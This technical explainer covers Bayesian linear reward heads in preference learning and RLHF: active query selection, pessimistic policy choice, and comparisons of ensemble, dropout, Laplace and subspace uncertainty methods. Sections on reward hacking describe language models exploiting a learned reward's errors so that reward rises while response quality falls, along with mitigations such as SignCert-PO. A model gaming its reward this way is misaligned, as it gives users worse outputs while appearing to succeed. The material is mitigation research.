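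The regret formula makes planning necessary again, because V*_R requires an optimal policy for every sampled reward. Trinh and colleagues also rerun the classical sampler after each demonstration, and they list the computation this takes as a limitation. Their other criterion is whether the policy improves on an existing one by a chosen percentage. It suits a linear head better because it requires only the returns of those two policies. Given their feature counts, the improvement under each sample is w·(Φ_π − Φ_base) divided by w·Φ_base. This ratio is unreliable when the existing policy's return is close to zero, but using the difference alone avoids that problem.

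### Testing another agent's reward

A set of comparisons can also test an agent that learned its reward elsewhere. In the test from *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), the agent passes if it chooses the same trajectory as the person in every pair. This means that its weights w′ satisfy w′·z > 0 for every z, where z is the preferred trajectory's features minus the other's. To allow for small disagreements, the test drops pairs whose two trajectories have similar rewards under the posterior mean of w.

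Many questions are redundant. In the earlier example with three trajectories, the differences are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The second is the sum of the other two, so any agent that answers the first and third questions correctly will also answer the second correctly. In a driving simulation with artificial preferences, one test needed only six of the 100 original questions to classify every agent correctly. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the accuracy was 72%.

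Passing the test guarantees that the agent behaves optimally by the person's standards if the agent acts optimally under its own reward, that reward is linear in features it shares with the person, and the questions cover every relevant trade-off. In the earlier example, the third feature never varied, so an agent with weights (1, 0, 100) would pass even if the person strongly disliked that feature. The agent would then choose the policy with feature counts (4, 2, 50) over trajectory 3.

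## How are Bayesian linear heads used in language-model reward models?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually ends in a linear layer, so the methods for inferring w apply with little change. Researchers use them to choose which responses people should compare and to stop the language model from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

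### One embedding instead of a trajectory

The backbone reads a prompt x and a response y together and produces one list of numbers, or embedding, usually the hidden state of the last token. The reward is

r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y)

The probability that one response is preferred to another is σ(w·z), where σ is the logistic function, w is the reward head's weight vector, and z is the preferred response's features minus the other's. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use this model in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* and suggest obtaining the feature map φ by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model.

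Bayesian REX uses the same likelihood for Atari games, but with the difference between two feature counts instead of the difference between two embeddings. The posterior, its Laplace approximation and the standard deviation u(z) therefore have the same form.

The setting is simpler than a game in other ways. A response gets one score when it is complete, so there are no transition probabilities or discount factor, and no reward per step that a policy could collect by surviving. (A preference for long responses can still enter through the features.)

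A policy's expected reward is still w·Φ_π, where Φ_π is now the average embedding of the policy's responses. The policy changes during training, so the program has to keep generating and embedding new responses.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Das and colleagues give an example in which labelling randomly chosen prompts fails. Each of N prompts has two responses. The first response's features minus the second's equal (1, 0) for every prompt but one, where they equal (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights point along (0.5, 0.87), so the first response is better by the same amount for every prompt.

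With 1,000 prompts, their construction gives w a length of 13.8. If people label 50 random prompts, there is about a 90% chance that they never see the rare prompt and every answer favours the first response. The best-fitting weights of that length then point along (1, 0), which ranks the rare prompt's responses in the wrong order. A posterior would reveal the problem, because the answers contain no information about the second weight and so u(z) stays large for the rare prompt.

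Active Preference Optimization (APO), the method of Das and colleagues, uses this uncertainty to choose the questions:

1. For each prompt, find the pair of responses with the largest u(z).
2. Ask a person about the prompt whose pair has the largest u(z) of all.
3. Add the answer to the data, refit ŵ and update H.
4. After T questions, average the successive estimates of w and use the average to choose responses.

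In the example, APO's first two queries cover both kinds of prompt, and two correct answers are enough for the fitted weights to point in the true direction.

Das and colleagues prove that if the reward is linear in the features, the loss on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The bound also contains a factor √κ, where 1/κ is the smallest multiplier σ(w·z)(1 − σ(w·z)) that the model allows. In the example, κ is about a million, so the bound is uninformative until T is well above a million, although APO needs only two questions. Measuring loss on the worst prompt also matters, because random labelling loses 6.9 units of reward on the rare prompt but only 0.007 per prompt on average.

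In one experiment, Das and colleagues used features from GPT-2 to learn a preference for positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The reward model was more accurate when trained on 5% of the comparisons chosen by APO than on 40% chosen at random. A policy trained on the reward learned from 10% of the comparisons chosen by APO beat one based on a random 40% by 60 to 40. In a dialogue experiment with the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, APO also beat random selection by 60 to 40, with another reward model as the judge. That training set contained a deliberately high share of close calls, which may have made random selection look worse than usual.

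The version of APO in these experiments selects questions in batches and computes u(z) only once per batch, so two nearly identical pairs can both rank near the top even though the answer to one would make the other much less useful. It also ranks pairs only by uncertainty about the reward difference, regardless of how predictable the answer is.

D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, addresses both problems. It chooses the comparisons that make the determinant of H as large as possible, which makes the Laplace Gaussian as compact as possible. Adding one comparison raises the logarithm of the determinant by

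log(1 + m·u(z)²), where m = σ(ŵ·z)(1 − σ(ŵ·z))

Suppose one pair has an expected reward difference of 5 and u = 2, and another has an expected difference of 0 and u = 1. The gains are 0.03 and 0.22. APO would select the first pair, but D-optimal design selects the second because its answer is much harder to predict. Updating H after each choice also lowers the value of near-duplicates of pairs already chosen. But m depends on ŵ, which may be badly wrong with few labels.

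Shen, Sun and Ton apply classical optimal design to last-layer features in *Reviving The Classics* (2025). *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that recent papers adapt D-optimal design to preference collection in several ways.

### Sampling a reward to choose a response

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin choose among newly generated responses instead of a fixed pool. The language model writes several candidates for a prompt. They then draw one w from the last-layer Laplace posterior and select the candidate with the highest reward under that w. This is Thompson sampling, which selects each option with a frequency that roughly matches its posterior probability of being the best.

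The program then chooses a second candidate to compare with the first. It can favour candidates with high predicted scores, or the candidate whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. A setting α mixes the two criteria, from uncertainty alone at α = 0 to predicted score alone at α = 1.

Cercola and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with a reward model called PairRM providing the labels.

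| Comparisons used for training | Accuracy with random pairs | Accuracy with chosen pairs | Best α | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.7% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 63.5% | 1 | 1 |

Every value of α did better than random pairs, but the gain was largest at α = 1, where the posterior influenced only the choice of the first candidate. Comparing the two highest-scoring responses might work just as well, but Cercola and colleagues did not test this. They also trained the last two layers of the reward model, about six million weights, so the features were not strictly frozen. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether the language model's responses improved.

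A fixed-size head has a clear computational advantage over a standard Gaussian process, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. In a 10-dimensional optimisation test, the Gaussian process baseline ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the method with a linear head completed all 4,000.

### Pessimism when no one can answer more questions

Often the comparisons have already been collected and only the choice of policy remains. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this case in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, for rewards linear in known features. They show that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, while a pessimistic policy does well if the comparisons cover what a good policy would do.

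The true w lies, with high probability, inside an ellipsoid around the estimate ŵ:

(w − ŵ)′H₀(w − ŵ) ≤ c²

H₀ is the Hessian without its multipliers, so the ellipsoid is narrow in the directions that the comparisons tested. The number c depends on the required confidence, the number of weights and how flat the logistic function can become. Let d = Φ_π − v be the policy's average features minus a reference vector v, such as the average features of the starting model's responses. The reference is necessary because comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward. The lowest advantage over the reference that any w in the ellipsoid allows is

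L(π) = ŵ·d − c√(d′H₀⁻¹d)

A pessimistic learner picks the policy with the highest L. If the true w is in the ellipsoid, L never exceeds a policy's true advantage, and the best policy's L is below its true advantage by at most 2c√(d′H₀⁻¹d), where d is now the best policy's difference from the reference. The chosen policy's L is at least as high as the best policy's, so the loss relative to the best policy is at most this amount. The bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and it holds however poorly they cover the others.

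Maximising ŵ·d has no such guarantee, because the search can select any policy whose reward happens to be overestimated. Suppose each style of response has its own feature and people compare each style with a standard one. One style is truly better by 0.8 and appears in 1,000 comparisons. Another 100 styles are no better than the standard and appear in four comparisons each. The probability that at least one of these 100 wins all four of its comparisons by chance is 99.8%. With β = 1 and a prior variance of 1, the Laplace approximation gives the following estimates.

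| Style | Comparisons won | Estimated advantage | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 690 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Rare but lucky | 4 of 4 | 1.04 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0 |

The point estimate favours the lucky style, and the lower bound favours the well-tested one.

A bound that must hold for every policy at once is much more cautious than the 5th percentile for one policy. With 512 weights, a Gaussian's 95% region extends about 24 standard deviations from the mean in every direction, whereas the 5th percentile is only 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. This penalty may rule out most improvements, so in practice researchers tune c. They also cannot use pessimism to determine which of two untested responses is better. In Das and colleagues' example, they could learn that only from a label for the rare prompt.

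### How easily could the update change direction?

Training a language model on a learned reward often leads to reward hacking, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses stops improving or falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this often happens because the reward model misjudges whether a response is better or worse than average.

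The training algorithm they start from, Dr.GRPO, writes several responses to each prompt and computes each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With a linear head, the advantage of response j is

A_j = w·(φ_j − φ̄)

where φ̄ is the group's average embedding. Changing w by a vector of length ε can change A_j by at most ε‖φ_j − φ̄‖, so the smallest change that could reverse its sign has length

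Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖φ_j − φ̄‖

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, which gives the most unfavourable advantage within a ball of radius ε around the head. It sets ε to a chosen percentile of the Δ values in each batch. Responses with Δ_j below ε get a negative multiplier, which reverses the direction in which training pushes them.

The calculation needs only the current head and the new responses, which makes it usable with a reward model that someone else has trained. But a ball treats all directions of w as equally uncertain. Ono and colleagues show algebraically that replacing it with the Laplace ellipsoid changes Δ_j to

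|A_j| / √((φ_j − φ̄)′H⁻¹(φ_j − φ̄))

This is how many posterior standard deviations the advantage is from zero. Computing H requires the reward model's training data. Ono and colleagues did not test this version.

The ball and the posterior can give very different results. Suppose the head is (0.5, 0.5), and after the comparisons the posterior standard deviation is 0.1 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Four responses have features that differ from their average by (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Every Δ_j is 0.5 under the ball, so SignCert-PO treats all four alike. Under the posterior, the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign is below one in a million for the first response but 31% for the second.

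Using the ellipsoid in the worst-case formula would still not make the update Bayesian. Averaging the advantage over the posterior gives A_j, so a learner concerned only with the average would not adjust the update. With an ellipsoid of one standard deviation, the worst-case formula gives the second response a multiplier of −1. This reverses the update as a deliberate form of caution, so training would make the response less likely even though its advantage is probably positive.

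Ono and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and follow instructions. The table shows how often a stronger model chose the trained model's response over the data set's reference response. AdvPO, an earlier pessimistic method, does use last-layer embeddings from the training data. BSPO discourages responses unlike those in the data.

| Task and model | Before training on the reward | Dr.GRPO | AdvPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
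|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

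SignCert-PO does best in five of the six settings, although its lead is small for the 3B models. On the instruction task, ordinary training makes both models worse than they were at the start, and SignCert-PO prevents this.

Most of the gain for Pythia 1B comes from giving less weight to close calls. Setting the multipliers by |A_j| alone raises the win rate from 21.0% to 54.3%, and including the distance ‖φ_j − φ̄‖ adds another 5.7 points. The best percentile for ε differs between models. For Pythia 1B, the win rate is 20% at the 10th percentile and 60% at the 40th, while the 10th works best for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Ono and colleagues chose the settings of every method using the stronger model's verdicts, which would not be available if the true reward were unknown.

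### Making the features random too

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) puts a distribution on both the features and the head. The reward is w·θ, where θ is a random feature vector for each response, w is a random head shared by all responses, and both vectors have non-negative entries. For each response, the backbone outputs the parameters of a distribution over θ instead of a single embedding. Training fits these distributions and the backbone together by variational inference. The priors encourage most entries to be close to zero, so each response activates few features and the head gives many features almost no weight.

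If a feature and its weight are independent, the variance of their product is

E[w]²Var(θ) + E[θ]²Var(w) + Var(w)Var(θ)

A Bayesian linear head on frozen features accounts for uncertainty in the weights but not in the features. For example, if a weight has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and an independent feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, the reward's standard deviation is 0.80. With the feature fixed at 1, it is 0.50.

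This extra spread does not measure all of the uncertainty about the backbone, because one trained network still produces the distribution over θ and can make it narrow even for a response it represents poorly. The training objective also weakens the priors. Bayes' rule would give the prior on each response's features a weight of 1, but Duan and colleagues found that 0.00001 worked well. The spread of θ is therefore better seen as regularisation than as a calibrated posterior.

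It seems effective as regularisation. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% for an ordinary reward model to 74.2%. On a test where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Duan and colleagues also found that in about a quarter of the test cases, the features alone would have ranked the pair wrongly, and near-zero weights in the head corrected the mistake.

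The evidence about downstream behaviour is more mixed. Duan and colleagues used the reward model to train two language models with eight billion parameters, and each improved on five of eight benchmarks and got worse on three. One model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 33% to 72%. Training on preferences is unlikely to have taught it that many facts, so the gain probably comes largely from a change in how it formats its answers. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses and preferred the trained model in 51% of their judgements and the original in 31%. This shows that the training helped, but not that it helped more than training with an ordinary reward model would have.

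### When the policy drifts away from the data

The comparisons usually involve responses from the starting model, and training then moves the policy away from those responses. During ordinary training in the Pythia 1B summary experiment, the reward model's agreement with the stronger judge on the policy's new responses averaged 53%, barely better than guessing. With SignCert-PO, it averaged 63%.

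Pessimism with a linear head limits the direction of this drift but not its distance. In the formula for L(π), doubling d doubles both the expected gain and the penalty, so if moving some way in a direction raises the lower bound, moving twice as far raises it twice as much. Suppose people compared summaries of 20 to 40 words and preferred the longer ones. A head with a length feature would learn a positive weight on length with little uncertainty, and the lower bound would keep rising even at 200 words, a length nobody had judged.

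A separate mechanism has to limit how far the policy moves from the starting model. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, which grows as the policy's word choices become less like the starting model's. When Ono and colleagues made this penalty very small, true quality collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

A frozen backbone adds a further limit, because the head gives a new kind of bad response the same reward as any good one with the same embedding. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the smallest change that reverses an advantage's sign is never larger when the whole network can vary than when only the head can. Considering only the head therefore tends to make the sign look more secure than it is. Their experiments trained the backbone, and Δ_j still had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the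 same under random changes to the whole network. But that test measures only how stable the sign is, not whether it is correct.

Collecting new comparisons of the policy's current responses is a more direct remedy. Refitting a linear head to them takes little computation, but it helps only if the frozen features capture what has changed. Retraining the whole reward model can also change the features. In the Pythia 1B experiment, repeatedly retraining the reward model during training raised the win rate of Dr.GRPO from 21.0% to 57.6%, nearly as much as SignCert-PO did. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. Both results with retraining come from single runs.

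## How does their uncertainty compare with that of ensembles and other Bayesian methods?

A posterior over the reward head leaves out uncertainty in the features. Most other methods let more of the network vary but measure the resulting spread less directly. In the few direct comparisons, no method is best in every case, and the linear head's results depend heavily on the backbone.

### What each method treats as uncertain

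| Method | What varies | Source of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | The last layer's weights | A posterior |
| Ensemble of heads | Small networks on top of frozen features | Separate training runs |
| Ensemble of adapters | Small additions to the backbone's weights | Separate training runs |
| Dropout | Which units are switched off | Random masks |
| Laplace over more layers | Adapters, or every weight | The curvature around one trained network |
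| Subspace inference | Every weight, along a few hundred directions | A posterior |
| Gaussian process | The reward function itself | A posterior, given a kernel |

An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same comparisons from different random starting weights, and the standard deviation of their predictions serves as the uncertainty. When the members are adapters on a shared backbone, they usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a layer's original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and rank-16 matrices, training changes about 131,000 weights instead of 17 million. Because adapters sit inside the backbone, each member has slightly different features.

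The random starting weights act as a prior. In the earlier example with a third feature that never varied, no comparison depends on the third weight, so plain gradient descent leaves it where it started. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 1, an ensemble of linear heads gives about the same uncertainty as the posterior for the policy with feature counts (4, 2, 50). If they have a standard deviation of 0.01, the third weight contributes only 0.5 to the spread instead of 50. Small ensembles also estimate the spread poorly, and the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35% with five members and about 16% with 20.

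Dropout switches off random units and treats each random mask as a separate model. Suppose a mask removes each feature with probability 0.5 and doubles the ones that remain. Feature i then contributes a standard deviation of |w_iφ_i| to the reward. With the fitted weights (0.81, 0.27, 0), the policy with feature counts (4, 2, 50) has a standard deviation of 3.3 under dropout, compared with 50.1 under the posterior. The third feature adds nothing to the dropout figure because its fitted weight is zero, even though there is no evidence about that weight. The formula does not depend on the number of comparisons, so the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Brown and colleagues mention this known objection to dropout.

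The Laplace approximation can cover more than the last layer. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares several Bayesian methods for adapters on question-answering tasks, including one that fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter and uses shortcuts to keep the Hessian manageable.

A linear head with a Gaussian prior is already a Gaussian process, but other kernels allow rewards that are not linear in the features. A Gaussian process with such a kernel could learn that someone likes tea with milk or lemon but not both. But its computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so 62,000 comparisons would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, whereas inverting the Hessian of a 512-weight head takes about 10⁸. None of the method comparisons below includes a Gaussian process with such a kernel.

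### Bayesian REX against an ensemble and dropout

In 2020, Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with two other methods on the same five Atari games and twelve ranked recordings. One was an ensemble of five T-REX networks, each with different starting weights and trained on different snippets of the games. The other used 50 dropout masks on the last layer and learned its features from the ranking alone. The table shows the scores of policies trained on the learned rewards. Its first column covers both Bayesian REX policies, one trained on the mean reward and the other on the MAP reward.

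| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,505 and 5,870 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 391 and 393 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 135 and 488 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 606 and 735 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 961 and 1,119 | 1,165 | 388 |

Dropout clearly outperforms Bayesian REX in Beam Rider, while the ensemble's lead over it in Space Invaders is well within the noise. Bayesian REX had the benefit of the self-supervised tasks, but it beat dropout in the other four games even with features trained only on the ranking.

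These scores reflect the quality of the reward function, not of the uncertainty. The 0.05-VaR is a better test of the uncertainty. The next table counts the games in which the 0.05-VaR ranks policies A to D correctly, and the games in which it ranks the do-nothing policy below policy D.

| Method | A to D in the right order | Idle policy below D |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Ensemble | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
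| Dropout | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In every game, the ensemble's mean prediction is already lower for the idle policy than for policy A, the weakest of the four, so its success with the idle policy does not come from its uncertainty. Its bounds rank the other policies badly, and in Breakout they reverse the order completely.

One reason is that the ensemble's bound includes differences between runs as well as uncertainty about the reward. Bayesian REX uses a policy's average feature counts, so its bound reflects only uncertainty about the reward. Brown and colleagues shifted each network's predictions so that policy A's average return is 0, yet the ensemble's bound for A in Beam Rider is −119.5. Since all five networks give A the same average, that figure can only come from differences between runs.

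Dropout has the opposite weakness. In Seaquest, its bound for the idle policy is 10,479, against 214 for policy D. Bayesian REX also wrongly gives the idle policy a higher bound than policy D in that game. The Breakout test was harder for the other methods because their idle game lasted 99,994 steps, while the one for Bayesian REX lasted only 7,000.

### Four methods on language-model backbones

*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates on a much larger scale. It compares four ways of predicting which response people prefer:

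- 20 small heads on frozen embeddings, each a network with two layers of 128 units (the MLP-head ensemble).
- Eight LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head.
- Dropout with 20 masks before the final layer of a language model fine-tuned directly on the comparisons. The reward is a multiple of how much the fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the response.
- One Bayesian linear head with a Laplace approximation.

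The generic backbones are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others are Skywork reward models, which are versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters, already tuned on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and dropout need more computation, so *RewardUQ* tests them only on backbones with up to 4 billion parameters. The training sets are UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons; Skywork's preference data, with 77,000; and the Tulu 3 preference data, with 273,000. The test set is RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

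*RewardUQ* puts an interval around each method's reward estimate, extending two standard deviations either side for the MLP heads and dropout but half a standard deviation for the linear head. A Gaussian interval that narrow contains the true value 38% of the time. *RewardUQ* also drops the multipliers from the Hessian and ignores the covariance between responses. Its results therefore apply to one practical version of the linear head, not to its exact posterior.

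Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of confident ones among them (those whose two intervals do not overlap). The ranking score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

The score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. Three hypothetical models, tested on 1,000 pairs, show how the score depends on both accuracy and uncertainty.

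| Model | Right (confident) | Wrong (confident) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful uncertainty | 800 (600) | 200 (40) | 0.60 |
| Always confident | 800 (800) | 200 (200) | 0.40 |
| Always confident, more accurate | 900 (900) | 100 (100) | 0.62 |

When two models are equally accurate, the one with useful uncertainty estimates easily ranks higher. But a more accurate model with no uncertainty estimates can outrank it, so a high rank does not prove that a model's intervals are good.

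*RewardUQ* measures calibration separately. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often the predictions are correct. A second measure applies the same idea to the bounds but counts only violations, such as a lower bound of 0.7 on preferences that hold 60% of the time. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would therefore score perfectly.

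The Bayesian linear head gets the highest ranking score in most settings but trails the MLP-head ensemble when both train on UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* also used UltraFeedback to tune the methods, trying 27 hyperparameter combinations for the MLP heads and nine for the linear head, so tuning may explain part of the ensemble's lead.

The choice of backbone matters more than the choice between these two methods. Both gain a lot from a Skywork backbone, which improves accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions, especially for the linear head. On generic Qwen3, both fall behind the adapters and dropout because, unlike those methods, a head on frozen embeddings cannot change the features. But the Skywork models had been trained on about 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains, and a posterior over the head leaves out any uncertainty about what they learned from those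 comparisons.

Larger backbones bring diminishing gains in the ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grow, the share of confident mistakes falls more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rises.

The methods differ little in calibration. Their ECE is typically below 0.10, and the error of their bounds is typically below 0.04. The clearest exception is the MLP-head ensemble, whose bounds are much less reliable on the generic 32-billion-parameter backbone. Small models often give probabilities near 0.5 and are slightly overconfident when they don't.

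A low ECE is weak evidence of good epistemic uncertainty. Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's predictions with one fitted number, was often competitive with Bayesian methods on standard question-answering tests, even though it has no posterior and cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. In another of their tests, the methods' performance converged as the training set grew.

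*RewardUQ* studies the uncertainty estimates in isolation, so it does not train a policy on any of these rewards. Its ranking therefore cannot show which method would best prevent a language model from exploiting errors in the reward.

### A filter that follows each answer

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, consider a robot that learns from one answer at a time. Their reward function is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. With a state of 17 numbers it has about 5,400 weights, and a full covariance matrix for them would have 29 million entries. Their method, Preference EKF, limits inference to 200 directions:

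1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons with gradient descent, and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Find the main directions in which the snapshots vary, and stack them as the columns of a matrix A. Write the network's weights as θ = θ* + Az, where θ* is the final snapshot and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. Start with a Gaussian over z.
4. Ask the question with the highest expected information gain.
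5. Update the Gaussian with an extended Kalman filter, and return to step 4.

A last-layer posterior is the special case in which each column of A changes one last-layer weight. In Preference EKF, the columns change weights in all the layers, so the features vary too.

The filter replaces the logistic curve with a straight line at the current estimate. Let g measure how the difference between two clips' returns changes with z, and let p be the predicted probability of the answer that the person gives. With β = 1, μ and Σ the mean and covariance of z, and v an assumed noise variance, the update in its simplest form is

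H = p(1 − p)g, K = ΣH/(H′ΣH + v)

μ ← μ + K(1 − p), Σ ← Σ − KH′Σ

A surprising answer moves the mean further than an expected one. Each update uses only the latest answer, so the computation it needs does not grow with the number of earlier answers.

The fixed noise variance distorts the width of the posterior. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer should add p(1 − p)gg′ to the curvature, but the filter adds p²(1 − p)²gg′/v. With v = 0.07, the value Zhou and Biyik chose, a comparison with p = 0.5 counts about 3.6 times as much as it should, and one with p = 0.99 counts about a seventh as much. Zhou and Biyik found the method sensitive to its noise settings, so its uncertainty depends partly on tuning.

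Zhou and Biyik tested it on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour that includes simulated walking, pen twirling and maze navigation. They ran each task with 12 different random seeds, and each run had 60 questions after the eight initial comparisons. Simulated judges compared 50-step clips and got roughly 5 to 15% of the comparisons wrong. The table summarises how well each method predicted new answers over the course of learning, measured by log-likelihood.

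| Method | Gain from choosing questions instead of asking at random | Shortfall against Preference EKF |
|---|---|---|
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Laplace over the whole network | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.25 |

Last-layer MCMC, the method here most similar to Bayesian REX, did about as well as the subspace filter (p = 0.064). Both beat the ensemble, even though the ensemble trained every weight of five networks. The Laplace approximation covered the whole network and did far worse, so including more layers was not an advantage in itself. That result may depend on the Laplace approximation's prior, which gave each weight a standard deviation of only 0.03.

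Preference EKF and last-layer MCMC also had the best-calibrated predictions across the tasks, and they did best on three real robot tasks with success-or-failure labels. But with labels from many human judges, no method predicted the answers well, and choosing which questions to ask did not help any method. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the judges had different preferences, which a single reward function cannot represent.

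### Why last-layer sampling was slow

The large difference was in running time. With chosen questions, last-layer MCMC took 780 minutes and Preference EKF took 12. The ratio is about 64, although the paper's main text gives it as over 40. The ensemble took roughly five times as long as Preference EKF.

MCMC was slow because the program reran the chain after every answer, with 20 warm-up steps and 500 more. Zhou and Biyik probably did not retrain the earlier layers as well, though they do not say. When they ran less gradient descent after each answer, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods stopped learning, while last-layer MCMC still worked well.

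Bayesian REX is fast because it samples once, from a fixed set of comparisons. Rerunning its five-minute chain after each of 60 answers would take five hours. A linear head makes each step of a chain quick to compute, but the posterior still needs updating when new data arrive.

A new answer multiplies the posterior by a single logistic factor, so instead of starting again, a program can save time by reweighting its existing samples by σ(βw·z), where z is the preferred clip's features minus the other's. It needs a new chain only when a few samples hold most of the weight. With a Laplace approximation, it can start the search for the new peak at the old one. The Kalman filter would also work for a linear head, with the feature difference in place of g. Zhou and Biyik did not test these options.

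The Preference EKF experiments came close to testing a linear head on frozen features in three image tasks. A pretrained image network was tuned on 150 comparisons and frozen, and the filter was then run over 500 directions in a non-linear head. To save computation, the 512 image features were averaged over each clip before the head was applied. This gives the clip's exact mean reward with a linear head, but only an approximation with a non-linear one. Preference EKF did about as well as an ensemble, and dropout did worse. Laplace and last-layer MCMC were left out because they would have taken too much computation.

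### Better predictions did not produce better policies

Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the learned rewards, using only the recorded behaviour. The methods differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences, but their policies performed similarly, matching or falling slightly short of policies trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues had likewise found that accuracy on new comparisons poorly predicted the resulting behaviour.

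Training from recordings may hide some differences between the methods, because the learner cannot go far beyond them. If the recordings show only expert behaviour, the learner can do well by copying it and largely ignoring the reward. Zhou and Biyik also averaged the sampled rewards before training, so the width of the posterior had no direct effect on the policy. A cautious method such as PG-BROIL, which gives extra weight to the worst sampled rewards, would use that width and might show larger differences.
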